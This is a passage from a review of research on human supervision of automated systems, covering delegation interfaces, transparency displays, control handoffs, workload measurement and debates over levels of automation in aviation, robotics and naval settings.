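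Delegation still involves a trade-off between workload and unpredictability, because the operator has to spend time to be able to predict what the automation will do. However, it lets the operator spend that time on the few choices that matter. Learning the plays and what each limit covers also takes effort, but most of it comes in training, when the operator has no aircraft to supervise.

### What the RoboFlag experiments found

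Early evidence for delegation came from RoboFlag, a simulated game in which one person supervises a team of robots trying to capture an opponent's flag. *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments with a simple form of Playbook, in which participants supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. They used automated plays, sent robots to waypoints by hand, or did both.

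In the first experiment, participants could not predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. They succeeded more often and finished faster with the delegation interface. Because the unpredictability came from the opponent, the result shows that delegation helped the whole system cope with varied situations, but not that it made the robots easier to predict.

The second experiment came closer to testing the trade-off. Participants performed best when they could use both plays and manual control, but they also reported slightly more workload. One likely reason is that they had to keep deciding which to use. For many missions, the better results would justify this small increase.

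The third experiment compared eight interfaces that differed in how detailed the participant's orders could be and in whether a play could go to one robot or to several at once. Flexible interfaces led to better performance than restricted ones when there were four robots, but not when there were eight.

A shortage of time could explain this. If, for example, each robot needed a six-second manual correction every 30 seconds, four robots would take up 24 of every 30 seconds, leaving six for planning. Eight would need 48, so the operator would have the option of manual control but could not use it often enough to matter. Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, likewise treat autonomy as necessary to keep workload tolerable when one person manages several robots. Delegation may therefore work best for operators who are busy but not yet overloaded, even though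 overloaded operators need help most.

The RoboFlag team also built a computer model of the operator's tasks and ran it repeatedly with random variation. The model closely reproduced the differences in workload between interfaces. In another model of RoboFlag, one of the two main factors was the probability that the operator would have to step in manually. Developers could use such models to compare interfaces before building them, if they can estimate how often the automation will need correcting.

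In a later RoboFlag experiment, 12 paid participants supervised more or fewer robots than their opponent, again with flexible or restricted control. Researchers already knew that operators limited to automation struggled when they had fewer robots than an equally capable opponent. With a restricted interface, operators do not have to choose between methods, but they also cannot compensate when the standard play is not good enough.

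These experiments support the idea that delegation raises competency but modestly increases workload. Their main results concern success, speed and workload, so the effect on unpredictability is still largely inferred from how delegation works. Two years later, Miller and Parasuraman listed better situation awareness among the benefits of flexible delegation, along with "more balanced mental workload", which is a weaker claim than less workload.

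### When no play fits

A play is most useful in the situations its designers had in mind. In others, the operator may have no suitable play or only one that fits poorly. Researchers working for the US Army, including Miller, called these situations "non-optimal play environments" and studied some of them in three experiments.

The researchers thought that operators who usually rely on plays might get less practice at manual control, expect a play to exist for everything, or pay less attention to what the vehicles are doing. Operators might also call a play because it is available, even when it is wrong for the situation. Bainbridge's warning about lost skill applies here in a milder form, because the automation has not failed but the operator still has to recognise that it is unsuitable.

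How much this matters depends on how often plays fit. Suppose that a mission takes 120 seconds of the operator's time by hand and 20 seconds with a play that fits. If the play does not fit, the operator spends the same 20 seconds ordering it, 40 seconds discovering the problem and 150 seconds doing the job by hand, because they are out of practice. If *p* is the share of missions that the plays fit, the average time in seconds is

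20*p* + 210 × (1 − *p*)

The average time is less than the 120 seconds needed by hand whenever the plays fit at least 48 per cent of missions. At 90 per cent, the average is 39 seconds. But each mission that does not fit takes 210 seconds, 75 per cent longer than by hand, and unusual missions may well coincide with other problems. Plays can therefore lower average workload while raising its peak, much as the flight management system does during a late runway change. The calculation also leaves out cases in which the operator never notices the poor fit.

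A good test of a playbook should include missions that its designers did not plan for. Experimenters should measure how quickly operators abandon an unsuitable play and how well they then manage without it. A flexible interface should have an advantage in these missions, since an operator can keep the parts of a play that work and give detailed instructions for the rest.

### Delegation in military projects

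Perceptronics Solutions, an American firm, worked with Parasuraman on a delegation interface for army ground robots. In *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload* (2007), Freedy, Weltman and colleagues planned to test it in a simulation where one operator directs two ground vehicles and a surveillance helicopter in a search for roadside bombs. The operator could choose a mission template, fill in some of its details and let the automation complete the plan.

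Freedy and his co-authors warned that if automation adapts without the user's approval or knowledge, the harm from unpredictability may outweigh the benefits. They also thought delegation might increase workload or spread it unevenly, and that operators might take too long to switch between tasks. They considered RoboFlag a partial validation of delegation on a relatively simple task, and wanted more realistic tests before anyone used it in a battlefield system.

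The design by Freedy and colleagues shows how difficult it is to keep the operator in charge of everything. Part of the software would choose which information to display, and mission events or the operator's performance could turn automation on or off. Freedy and colleagues were also concerned that the interface might overload the operator, so they added a software assistant, which the operator could switch off, to suggest the next action and point out urgent problems. An interface that changes its own display may be harder to predict, even when operators delegate the vehicles' tasks themselves.

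NATO's *Supervisory Control of Multiple Uninhabited Systems* (2012) reports on a workshop that compared 13 demonstration systems for controlling uncrewed vehicles. Some had been through field trials and others were laboratory studies. All of them dealt with positioning vehicles or observing, so they offered little guidance on tasks such as using weapons or supervising a fuel convoy. The workshop's evaluator concluded that engineers and operators still needed models for deciding how to divide work between people and machines.

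### Mixed delegation for uncrewed naval vessels

Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, have since tried to supply part of that guidance. In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) started from an eight-level NASA scale and designed two ways of supervising a fleet of uncrewed boats. In "task delegation", the automation proposes tasks and the operator picks one. If the operator does not choose in time, the automation goes ahead with its own proposal. In "goal delegation", the operator sets goals, and the automation generates tasks and starts the best one. The operator can intervene only after that task has begun.

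Two experts in naval operations tried an interface for each arrangement in a scenario that became more urgent in three steps. Neither interface was clearly better throughout, so the team combined them and had two more experts evaluate the result.

In the combined version, the automation gathers and filters information, then suggests what it means and why. The operator can view the unfiltered data on demand. The automation also ranks possible actions, but the operator can add others and overrule the ranking. It carries out routine manoeuvres, such as keeping the boats clear of one another, without asking, but needs the operator's approval for safety-critical actions.

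Having an operator approve only the critical actions is a sensible way to use limited attention, because the operator avoids many trivial decisions and still cannot be surprised by the most dangerous actions. If 36 of 40 actions an hour are routine and each approval takes 20 seconds, the operator spends 80 seconds on approvals instead of 800. But this works only if somebody correctly decides beforehand which actions are critical. A routine change of course could become dangerous if a fishing boat is nearby.

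In the more detailed version of the design, "approval" can also be passive, because a safety-critical action proceeds either when the operator approves it or when a visible countdown runs out. An operator busy with another boat could miss the countdown and so permit the action by doing nothing. Crews can lock critical tasks to this human-approved mode before a mission, but a missed countdown would still let the action proceed unless the countdown is also removed.

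van Tuijn and colleagues themselves list confusion about the current mode as a disadvantage, along with excessive reliance on the automation's early interpretation. The experts' comments are useful evidence that a single level of delegation would not suit the whole mission. But four experts cannot show that the combined version reduces workload or surprises, and the researchers acknowledge that its claimed benefits still need a full evaluation.

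### What should the automation report?

Delegation leaves some choices to the automation, so the designer has to decide how much to tell the operator about them. Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, argues that transparency makes no sense in most circumstances if it means showing the operator everything. People cannot keep track of everything the automation does, and why, if the automation is also to save them mental effort.

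The strength of this argument depends on how long it takes to follow a decision compared with making it. Let *m* be the seconds an operator needs to make a decision, *r* the seconds needed to follow the automation's decision, and *v* the share of decisions that the operator follows. The time saved on *n* decisions is

*n* × (*m* − *v* × *r*)

At the earlier figures of 50 seconds to make a decision and 20 to check one, an operator who checks all 40 delegated decisions still saves 1,200 seconds an hour, so full transparency would reduce the saving without eliminating it. But if the operator also wants to know why the planner rejected each alternative, each check may take 45 seconds, and the saving falls to 200 seconds. Miller is therefore right about operators who try to reconstruct all the automation's reasoning, but a designer may still be able to show every action in a form that operators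 can check quickly.

Miller proposes that delegation should shape what the automation communicates. One way to apply this is to treat an order as a statement of what the operator already expects. After an operator orders an "Overfly" west of the river, the software should report if closed airspace rules out that route or if the aircraft will arrive too late to take the picture in daylight, but it doesn't need to send a message at each waypoint.

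If only five of the 40 decisions depart from the operator's order, following those five at 20 seconds each takes 100 seconds an hour instead of 800. The operator does not know every detail but is told about those that conflict with the order. This could reduce both workload and unpredictability compared with a display that reports everything, because the operator no longer has to pick out important messages from routine ones.

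A display that reports only exceptions will miss any that the software fails to recognise. If a faulty position sensor places the aircraft west of the river when it is actually to the east, the software will report nothing. The operator may then take the silence to mean that all is well, much as a steady pressure gauge hid the leak in Bainbridge's example. Independent information, such as the aircraft's camera picture, would help the operator catch such errors.

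The order may also omit limits the operator cares about because they seem too obvious to mention, such as not flying over a friendly unit that is about to fire. A subordinate officer would probably know to ask about such a limit, but software that reports only departures from explicit orders will not flag it unless its designers or the operator have set it as a default.

### More information without more work

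Some experimental evidence suggests that explanations do not necessarily increase workload. In an experiment published in 2016 by Joseph Mercado, Jessie Chen and colleagues, participants managed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup. The first choice was wrong in three missions out of eight because of outside information, such as what the commander wanted.

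The researchers compared three levels of transparency. The lowest gave basic information about the plan, the next added the agent's reasoning, and the highest added what the agent predicted would happen. As transparency increased, participants were better at accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones. Their workload and response times did not increase.

This is good evidence that transparency does not always require extra effort from the operator. Participants had to evaluate the plans anyway, so the explanation may have replaced work they would otherwise have done. An operator who intended to leave the choice entirely to the agent would not have done that work, and might find the same explanation a burden.

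The agent was also wrong unusually often, which gave participants many chances to benefit from explanations. Suppose that explanations raise the share of bad recommendations an operator catches from 60 to 80 per cent. If three in eight recommendations are wrong, the explanations prevent about 75 errors in 1,000 decisions. If one in 100 is wrong, they prevent two, and the operator still has 1,000 explanations to read. For very reliable automation, it may be better to show the explanation on demand or only when the agent is unsure.

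### Transparency and handoffs among army aviators

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested transparency together with the handoff of control. Their participants were 24 US Army aviators who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. On a desktop simulator, they responded to lights and radio messages, kept a moving circle on target with a joystick and managed fuel. Automation could take over any of these four tasks.

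The system used a model to estimate workload from the tasks in progress, then used that estimate to decide when to offer or impose help. The transparent display had an extra panel that showed the estimate and the thresholds at which the system would act. Aviators could also use the panel to adjust, to some extent, how the system made its decisions. With the opaque display, they had only the switches for the individual tasks.

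In forced handoffs, the system took tasks over and gave them back on its own. In voluntary handoffs, a switch turned red to suggest automating a task or green to suggest taking it back, and the aviator decided. Voluntary handoffs are close to the intermediate arrangement that Johnson recommends. Every aviator completed a ten-minute session with each of the four combinations.

According to the study's summary, the transparent display increased workload, worsened multitasking and monitoring, and made it harder to predict what would happen next. The summary recommends opaque displays with voluntary handoffs as the default. However, most of the averages in the same document suggest that the transparent display had the opposite effects.

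| Average result | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Score for responding to lights | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Score for radio messages | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
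| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

With the transparent display, aviators multitasked more efficiently and scored slightly higher on the lights. Their average projection score rose from about 0.29 to 0.63. All three differences were statistically significant. Workload ratings given during the task and afterwards hardly differed between the two displays.

A mix-up over signs could explain part of the contradiction. Vogl and colleagues reversed the performance scores for their analysis so that a higher number meant more workload (the table above shows the original direction), and they may have forgotten this when they interpreted the results. But they did not reverse the projection scores, and the weights in their analysis also link the opaque display with poorer projection. Unless the printed averages are wrong, the experiment doesn't support making opaque displays the default.

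The combined statistical test also does not establish that transparency increased workload. Five of the ten measures in the "workload" set were performance scores, including the only two measures that differed reliably between the displays. The test shows that the overall pattern of results differed between the displays, but the ratings and bodily signals give no firm evidence that the aviators worked harder.

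However, transparency lowered average comprehension from about 0.78 to 0.70. Comprehension was lowest when the transparent display was combined with forced handoffs. One of the comprehension questions was which tasks had been automated in the previous round. Reading the panel may have left aviators less time to notice what the system was doing, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

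The evidence for voluntary handoffs is more straightforward. Average comprehension was 0.84 with voluntary handoffs and 0.64 with forced ones, perhaps because people remember a change better if they made it themselves. Scores for radio messages were also higher with voluntary handoffs, at 69 compared with 44. Aviators spent about 13 per cent of their time looking at the automated fuel task when the handoff was voluntary and 26 per cent when it was forced, so it seems they needed to watch automation more when they had not chosen to use it.

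One drawback of voluntary handoffs was that aviators answered questions about the immediate state of the displays less accurately, scoring about 0.56 on average compared with 0.64 when handoffs were forced. But they did not report more workload, unlike the participants in Bailey's experiment who had to decide for themselves when to automate tracking. The prompts may have removed much of the effort of deciding. The two experiments are not directly comparable, though, because Vogl's aviators could ignore a suggestion, so the voluntary and forced sessions may not have had the same automation at the same times.

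It is still uncertain how well the aviators could foresee what the automation would do. The projection questions included how many seconds remained until the next request for a workload rating, which the automation does not decide. The transparent panel should have made handoffs easier to anticipate, since it showed the workload estimate approaching a threshold. A direct test would be to stop the simulation shortly before a handoff and ask the aviators which task was about to change hands.

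### Has any design improved all three?

None of these experiments shows delegation or transparency reducing workload and unpredictability while also raising competency. In RoboFlag, results improved but workload rose slightly. In Mercado's experiment, decisions improved and workload stayed level. The aviators also improved on several measures of performance while their workload stayed level. They probably gained some foresight from the transparent display too, but the evidence for that is indirect.

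The missile game described earlier comes closer, since players did better and reported less workload when they could foresee the software agent's errors. The designers changed how the automation went wrong, without giving players more control or more to read. The game was simple and tested only one kind of situation, so it is weak evidence about competency across many situations. But it shows that workload, competency and predictability can improve together when foresight makes the operator's next action easier. A delegation interface or display would have to provide that kind of foresight to have the same effect.

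## Why have experiments not settled how the three are related?

Testing whether workload, competency and unpredictability trade off requires measuring all three well in the same experiment, and hardly any researchers have done this. Different measures of workload often disagree, few teams ask operators what they expect the automation to do, and most score competency on a handful of laboratory tasks. Researchers have also argued for years about whether some of the field's main concepts can support predictions.

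### Workload measures that disagree

Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2015) warned in *The Psychometrics Of Mental Workload* that ratings, secondary tasks and bodily signals may not correspond well, especially for an individual operator. If they all reflected one underlying quantity, they would rise and fall together. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019), in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, describe four simulation studies in settings such as nuclear plant control and uncrewed vehicles. Making the task harder always raised workload ratings and changed at least one bodily signal, but the pattern of signals differed between settings. Heart rate variability sometimes rose with demand, although researchers usually treat a fall as the sign of effort.

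Workload ratings also don't always match performance. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock compared NASA-TLX ratings with performance on tasks that seemed demanding enough for a shortage of mental capacity to impair performance. People who reported more workload did reliably worse on only four of ten performance measures. In the examples below, a negative correlation means people who gave higher ratings performed worse.

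| Task | People | Overall workload | Effort | Own performance rated as poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching for sensory signals, 36 minutes | 187 | −0.12 | +0.24 | −0.37 |
| Cognitive vigilance task, 36 minutes | 101 | −0.31 | +0.32 | −0.45 |
| Arithmetic under time pressure | 112 | −0.35 | +0.06 | −0.42 |
| Noticing changes while operating a ground robot | 150 | −0.23 | +0.01 | −0.23 |
| Spotting threats in the same mission | 150 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.12 |

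The strongest correlation between overall workload and performance, −0.35, accounts for only about 12 per cent of the differences in performance. In the cognitive vigilance task, people who reported more effort did better, while those who reported more overall workload did worse. Effort is one of the six items in the overall NASA-TLX score, so the score can combine items that have opposite relationships with performance.

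Some of this disagreement may arise because people use rating scales differently, with one person giving a 60 where another would give a 40. Matthews and colleagues note that measures may agree better when researchers compare each person with themselves. Experiments in which every operator tries every design should therefore be less affected by these differences than experiments that compare separate groups, such as the yoked experiment by Bailey and colleagues.

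Yeh and Wickens (1984), in *Why Do Performance and Subjective Workload Measures Dissociate?*, offered an explanation based on three experiments, and developed it into a fuller theory in 1988. They proposed that workload ratings depend mainly on how many tasks a person is doing at once, while performance depends more on whether the tasks compete for the same mental resources. Anything that leads people to try harder can also improve their performance while raising their workload ratings.

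A designer who relies on difficulty ratings could choose the interface with the worse performance. For example, one interface might give the operator two maps to watch, while another gives one map, spoken messages and an occasional button to press. Operators may rate the second as harder because it involves three tasks instead of two, but miss more on the first because they cannot look at both maps at once. In Taylor's ground robot experiment, participants with the sound alert noticed more map changes than those with the driving aid, but also reported working harder.

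In 2019 Peter Hancock and Gerald Matthews reviewed how well performance, ratings and bodily signals agree. They distinguished associations, in which two measures change as expected, from dissociations, in which they move in conflicting directions, and insensitivities, in which one changes and the other does not. They concluded that mismatches occur more often than existing theories imply. Designers can learn from these mismatches. If performance holds steady while ratings rise, the operator may be compensating and have little spare capacity for an emergency. If performance falls while ratings stay the same, the operator may not have noticed the problem.

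Mismatches between workload ratings and performance seriously complicate tests of the trade-off, though. If operators who invoke automation themselves try harder, their workload ratings may rise while their performance improves. A researcher who uses the ratings will then find that user control raises workload, while one who infers workload from performance may find that it lowers workload for the same operators.

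A weak measure also makes real effects hard to detect. If a design lowers workload by half a standard deviation, but the measure correlates only 0.3 with workload, the measure will fall by 0.15 standard deviations. An experimenter would need about 63 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change in workload directly, but about 700 to detect it through this measure. Bailey and colleagues had 18. A finding of "no significant difference in workload" from a group of that size does not rule out quite large differences.

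### Unpredictability mixed up with unreliability

Researchers seldom vary unpredictability on purpose, but they often vary it by accident when they change reliability. If an aid's errors follow no pattern that the operator can detect, and *p* is the share of its recommendations that are correct, the operator's uncertainty about whether the next one is correct is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

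The entropy is 0.72 bits for an aid that is right 80 per cent of the time and 0.97 bits for one that is right 60 per cent of the time, close to the 1 bit of a coin toss. Rovira and colleagues used these two reliability levels in their battlefield simulation, so their less reliable aid was probably also less predictable, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of reliability and predictability.

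An unreliable aid can still be predictable. If an aid is right only 20 per cent of the time, the uncertainty falls back to 0.72 bits, because the operator can expect it to be wrong most of the time. If its errors follow a pattern that the operator knows, as with the vehicles under trees, there may be no uncertainty.

The term "automation failure" adds to the confusion. Some researchers use it for software bugs, broken hardware and conditions the designers did not plan for, but also for automation surprises, in which the automation is unpredictable without being unreliable. Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a classification of failures in 2024 that drew 15 commentaries. In one, *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Chiou (2024) discusses the limits of the concept as researchers include more of the surrounding organisation in "the system", and argues for allowing several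 definitions. Several definitions can work if each team states its own, but anyone pooling experiments still has to check whether the automation was wrong or merely unexpected.

Teams that do try to measure unpredictability often ask people to rate it. These ratings reflect how predictable the automation seems, and people can be confident but wrong. Most of the airline pilots Sarter and Woods tested were confidently wrong about aborting a take-off. A better measure is to ask operators what the automation will do next and compare their answers with what it does, because this also catches gaps in their knowledge that they are unaware of.

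### Competency measured on a few tasks

Competency concerns all the situations a system may encounter, but an experiment can include only a few. In the air traffic control study by Griffiths and colleagues, the automation's only failures were missed conflicts. The students might have done better or worse if the automation had given a wrong climb command or lost track of an aircraft.

Even a test with no failures is limited evidence that failures are rare. If a crew handles 30 randomly chosen situations without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent. A standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit, with 95 per cent confidence, at three divided by the number of trials. Lowering that limit to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 situations without a failure. Experimenters also rarely choose situations at random, and tend to pick ones that occur often enough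 to analyse or that they expect to reveal a difference.

Field tests have the same problem on a larger scale. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, cite an estimate that an autonomous car would have to drive billions of miles before anyone could be confident about its safety statistics. They favour testing systems against computer models of the machine, its surroundings and its operator. But a model of the operator will be unreliable in situations where nobody has studied how operators behave.

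### What the experiments varied and measured

The table applies these points to some of the experiments described earlier. "Uncontrolled" means that a factor may have differed between conditions without anyone measuring it.

| Experiment | Workload | Competency | Unpredictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarter and Woods, airline pilots | Not measured | Observed on one simulated flight | Measured with questions and tasks |
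| Gajos and colleagues, menus | Related ratings only, such as frustration | Toolbar accuracy manipulated; speed measured on one task | Manipulated and rated |
| Daronnat and colleagues, missile game | Measured | Agent's accuracy manipulated; results measured in one game | Manipulated |
| Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, complacency | Taskload manipulated | Fault detection measured | Consistency of reliability manipulated; foresight not measured |
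| Parasuraman and Galster, RoboFlag | Measured | Measured in one game | Opponent's behaviour varied; robots' behaviour uncontrolled |
| Bailey and colleagues, space bar | Measured | Measured on four laboratory tasks | Uncontrolled |
| Melman and colleagues, steering | Measured | Lane-keeping measured on one route | Uncontrolled |
| Jamieson and Skraaning, nuclear crews | Measured | Measured after plant faults | Uncontrolled |
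| Griffiths and colleagues, air traffic | Measured | Measured on missed conflicts | Uncontrolled |
| Mercado and Chen, vehicle plans | Measured | Measured on choices between plans | Transparency manipulated; foresight not measured |
| Vogl and colleagues, army aviators | Measured | Measured on four laboratory tasks | Transparency and handoffs manipulated; foresight measured indirectly |

Only the menu study and the missile game varied how predictable the automation was while keeping its accuracy the same, and a mistake in either did no real harm. None of the 11 experiments measured competency over a stated range of situations.

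Even with better measurement, experimenters could not set workload or competency directly. They can change the number of aircraft, the planner's options or who switches the automation on, and then observe the effects on the operator and the results. Comparisons between people can also hide a trade-off. Skilled operators probably have less workload, better results and more foresight than beginners, so all three factors may seem to improve together, even though each operator might still have to give up some foresight to save effort. To detect this trade-off, experimenters need to test the same people under different arrangements or assign people to arrangements at random.

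### Are the concepts folk models?

Some critics think the problem lies in the concepts themselves. In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that human factors researchers rely too heavily on everyday explanations presented as science. Their main example was complacency, which researchers explain with other broad terms, such as overconfidence, that are no easier to measure. An investigator may infer from a missed warning that a pilot was complacent, then cite complacency as the reason the pilot missed it. No observation could disprove this explanation. Dekker and Hollnagel also objected to extending such ideas to situations very different from the original experiments.

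They made a similar complaint about situation awareness and recommended studying the observable behavior of people and machines instead of inferring uncertain states of mind. A researcher following this advice would record that an operator answered radio calls ten seconds late and checked the route twice in five minutes, without adding that the operator was overloaded or had lost awareness.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, defending situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They pointed to a large body of experiments and argued that researchers can measure these concepts through behaviour, bodily signals and ratings. For instance, researchers can check situation awareness against the facts, because an operator who reports that a valve is open is either right or wrong. They also argued that the concepts add information to performance scores, since two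 operators may perform equally well while one is close to the limit of what they can handle. A designer also has to know which problem caused an error, because an overloaded operator may need fewer tasks, while one who has lost track of events may need a better display.

Researchers can make even complacency testable by defining it independently of the missed signal. In 2000 Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that operators are complacent only if they check automation less often than an ideal monitor would. In a simple version of this idea, each check costs *c*, faults occur at a rate of *λ* and every second that a fault goes unnoticed costs *h*. If the operator checks every *T* seconds, a fault waits *T* ÷ 2 seconds on average, so the cost per second is

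*c* ÷ *T* + *λhT* ÷ 2

This is lowest when *T* = √(2*c* ÷ *λh*). If faults become four times rarer, the ideal interval between checks doubles. By this standard, an operator who then checks half as often is behaving sensibly, even if a fault goes unnoticed for longer, while one who checks a tenth as often is complacent, even if nothing goes wrong.

Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism is convincing when people infer a mental state from an error and then use it to explain the same error, but less so when researchers measure the state separately and use it to predict what happens next. However, later evidence that workload measures disagree has weakened the 2008 defence of workload, at least if workload means a single quantity. Matthews and colleagues suggest that researchers could keep a workload scale as a tool if it predicts errors or other important outcomes, or look for the several distinct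 things that current scales combine. Wang and Pinto also take a practical view, calling such hidden states controversial but useful for engineering.

Unpredictability is less open than workload to the criticism that it is a folk model, because researchers can compare an operator's forecast with what the automation does. Even so, they measure unpredictability less than workload or competency.

### Can levels of automation predict performance?

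Researchers have also disagreed about the scales they use to describe automation. In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published an article by the engineer David Kaber alongside replies from other researchers. Kaber acknowledged that experiments on levels of automation had given inconsistent results, but he wanted to improve the scales instead of abandoning them. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) explains that he proposed adding detailed descriptions of how people respond at each level. His example was the scale for automated vehicles from SAE, an engineering standards body. For each level, a designer would learn how the division of work affects the driver's performance, workload and situation awareness, both normally and when something goes wrong.

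His best argument was that designers have to divide work between people and machines before they can test the finished system, and levels give them a convenient starting point. Discarding the scales without a replacement could leave designers with only intuition.

Jamieson and Skraaning replied that finer scales would need even more data, and that researchers had failed to collect enough for the existing ones. They listed five experiments with participants other than students. With more automation, routine performance got worse in one (a rank correlation of −0.82), improved in another (+1) and did not change reliably in the other three. They suspected that the concept itself was faulty, in which case more detail would not help.

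According to a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, several airlines had written policies that ranked cockpit automation in simple hierarchies of levels. The airlines learned from experience that pilots can combine the autopilot, autothrottle and other features in ways that do not form a single ranking. They then let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone present found levels useful, and nobody did.

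This is good evidence that levels make a poor operating policy for complex equipment, but weaker evidence that they cannot predict performance. Pilots may find a ranking useless in the cockpit even if more automation slows their response to failures. Five small experiments are also unreliable evidence, and Jamieson and Skraaning had doubts about the ranking method, which they took from the 2014 meta-analysis. Still, anyone who wants designers of safety-critical systems to rely on these predictions should have to show that they work in those systems.

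Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich argued that levels of automation lead designers to ask the wrong question. Designers who ask only who does a task may overlook how people and machines depend on each other while doing it. Their alternative, "coactive design", has designers work out what each party needs to observe and predict about the other, and how each can direct the other. In the Overfly mission, two planners could have the same level because both fly a route unless the operator vetoes it. But if only one displays its next turn and accepts a small correction, that planner will be much easier to predict and direct. The level of automation alone therefore does not determine how unpredictable the automation is, which makes this the most relevant objection for the three-way trade-off.

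However, coactive design requires more work. Kaber notes that it depends on data about what people and machines can do and how the work will flow, which a team may not have at the start of a project.

In his reply to Kaber, Miller objected to dividing a continuous range of behaviour into blocks and treating everything inside a block as the same. He gave the example of an e-mail filter, which might delete some messages, move others to a junk folder and merely mark the rest. Assigning one level to the whole filter would hide differences that matter to the user. Miller accepted that simplification is valuable when it removes distracting detail, but argued that researchers do not yet know which details are safe to ignore and need better models before they can build a good scale.

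In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), Wickens defended the scales, arguing that both simpler and more elaborate versions of the trade-off model could address some of Kaber's concerns about design. Mica Endsley took a middle position by treating the level of automation as one variable in a broader model that also includes the interface.

By 2019 Kaber was recommending the original scales mainly for the early stages of a project, followed by coactive design and other methods as the team built and tested the system. This division is sensible because a team can use levels to describe the options it is considering, as long as it doesn't use them to predict workload or foresight.

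### Attempts at quantitative prediction

A few researchers have tried to make numerical predictions. One of the oldest relationships, the Hick–Hyman law, links the time a person needs for a simple choice to the choice's uncertainty in bits. Plausible values for pressing one of several buttons are 0.2 seconds plus 0.15 seconds per bit, so a choice among three options takes about 0.44 seconds and a choice among four takes 0.50. In the earlier worked example, checking a planner's choice took 20 or 25 seconds, because the operator had to understand a situation rather than press a matching button. The law supports the idea that more uncertain choices take longer, but it cannot predict how long they take in supervisory control.

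Three software tools developed with NASA funding address automation more directly. They use a model of whether an operator will notice a change on a display. The operator is less likely to notice the change if it is faint, unexpected or far from where they are looking, or if they are busy.

The Automation Design Advisor Tool evaluates flight management systems. It scores six aspects of a design, including how noticeable mode changes are and how complex the modes are. The complexity score is one of the few attempts to estimate unpredictability from a design. It depends on how many modes there are, how they interact and whether the pilot or the automation triggers a change. Five raters used the tool to assess three systems. A commercial system with known problems scored lowest, a newer corporate design came next, and one by human factors specialists scored highest. The developers had expected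 this order, but four of the five raters had human factors training and may have expected it too. Nobody compared the scores with how often pilots were surprised.

The MIDAS-FAST model simulates an operator controlling a robotic arm like the one on the International Space Station. It predicts that as the degree of automation rises, operators will look less often at the display that would reveal a fault. In an experiment with 36 trained participants, more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload but impaired the response to failures. The model's predictions of the failure response correlated 0.97 with the results across the three degrees of automation tested. If that correlation was calculated from only three averages, it is weaker evidence than it appears, because three pairs of unrelated numbers would show a positive correlation at least that high about 8 per cent of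 the time.

The S-PRINT model, designed for long space missions, combines the degree of automation with its reliability, how noticeable a failure is, and whether a failed aid gives wrong advice or none. Its developers tested it in four conditions, in which a decision aid for cabin air equipment was either working or unexpectedly absent and the operator's other task was either easy or hard. Predicted and actual times correlated at 0.99 for detecting a fault and 0.88 for repairing it. Four pairs of unrelated numbers would reach 0.99 only about once in 200 times, so the detection result is unlikely to be luck. But much of the agreement could come from the obvious difference between having the aid and losing it.

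A high correlation also does not show that the predicted times were right. Predictions of 10, 20, 30 and 40 seconds correlate perfectly with actual times of 30, 60, 90 and 120 seconds. A designer who needs to know whether an operator can respond within a minute has to check the size of the errors as well.

These tools and the RoboFlag model can sometimes predict workload or responses to failure for a well-understood task, but none of them predicts how much workload an operator would have to accept to gain a given amount of competency or predictability. That would require data on all three from the same operators, which the experiments have not provided.

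### When does a measurement justify intervening?

Even an accurate measure of workload would not show when an adaptive system that monitors the operator should act. *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation* (Vogl, 2026) distinguishes four claims: that a sensor has detected a real change in the operator; that the change is overload and not, for example, stress or productive effort; that an error is likely; and that the system's help would prevent it. Establishing one of these claims does not establish the next.

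Some of the studies Vogl reviews show why each step needs its own evidence. In one, pilots in a simulator showed physical signs of fatigue while their performance stayed relatively stable. In another, tasks switched between person and machine more often when the trigger was heart rate than when it was performance, but more frequent switching was not necessarily better, and the benefits differed from task to task.

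Vogl proposes a system that checks the evidence at six stages: sensing, signal quality, comparison with the operator's normal state and current task, identification of a mental state, forecasting, and the decision whether to act. If the system cannot identify the mental state, it can skip that step and forecast errors directly from the readings, provided that this method has been validated separately. It can also take no action. But if the forecast is unreliable, the system must not treat the operator as safe and must use a response planned in advance.

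In a hypothetical example, a pilot is flying an approach by hand, and the system estimates the risk of drifting off course as the aircraft meets the radio beam that leads to the runway. Head movements spoil the EEG, so the system discards it. The pilot's other readings are high, but no higher than expected at this point in a flight, and the system cannot distinguish useful engagement from strained effort. It applies no label to the pilot's state, forecasts a low risk and does not intervene. Later the pilot looks at a smaller part of the display, answers the radio more slowly and starts to drift off course. The system can now make an easily reversible change without taking the controls.

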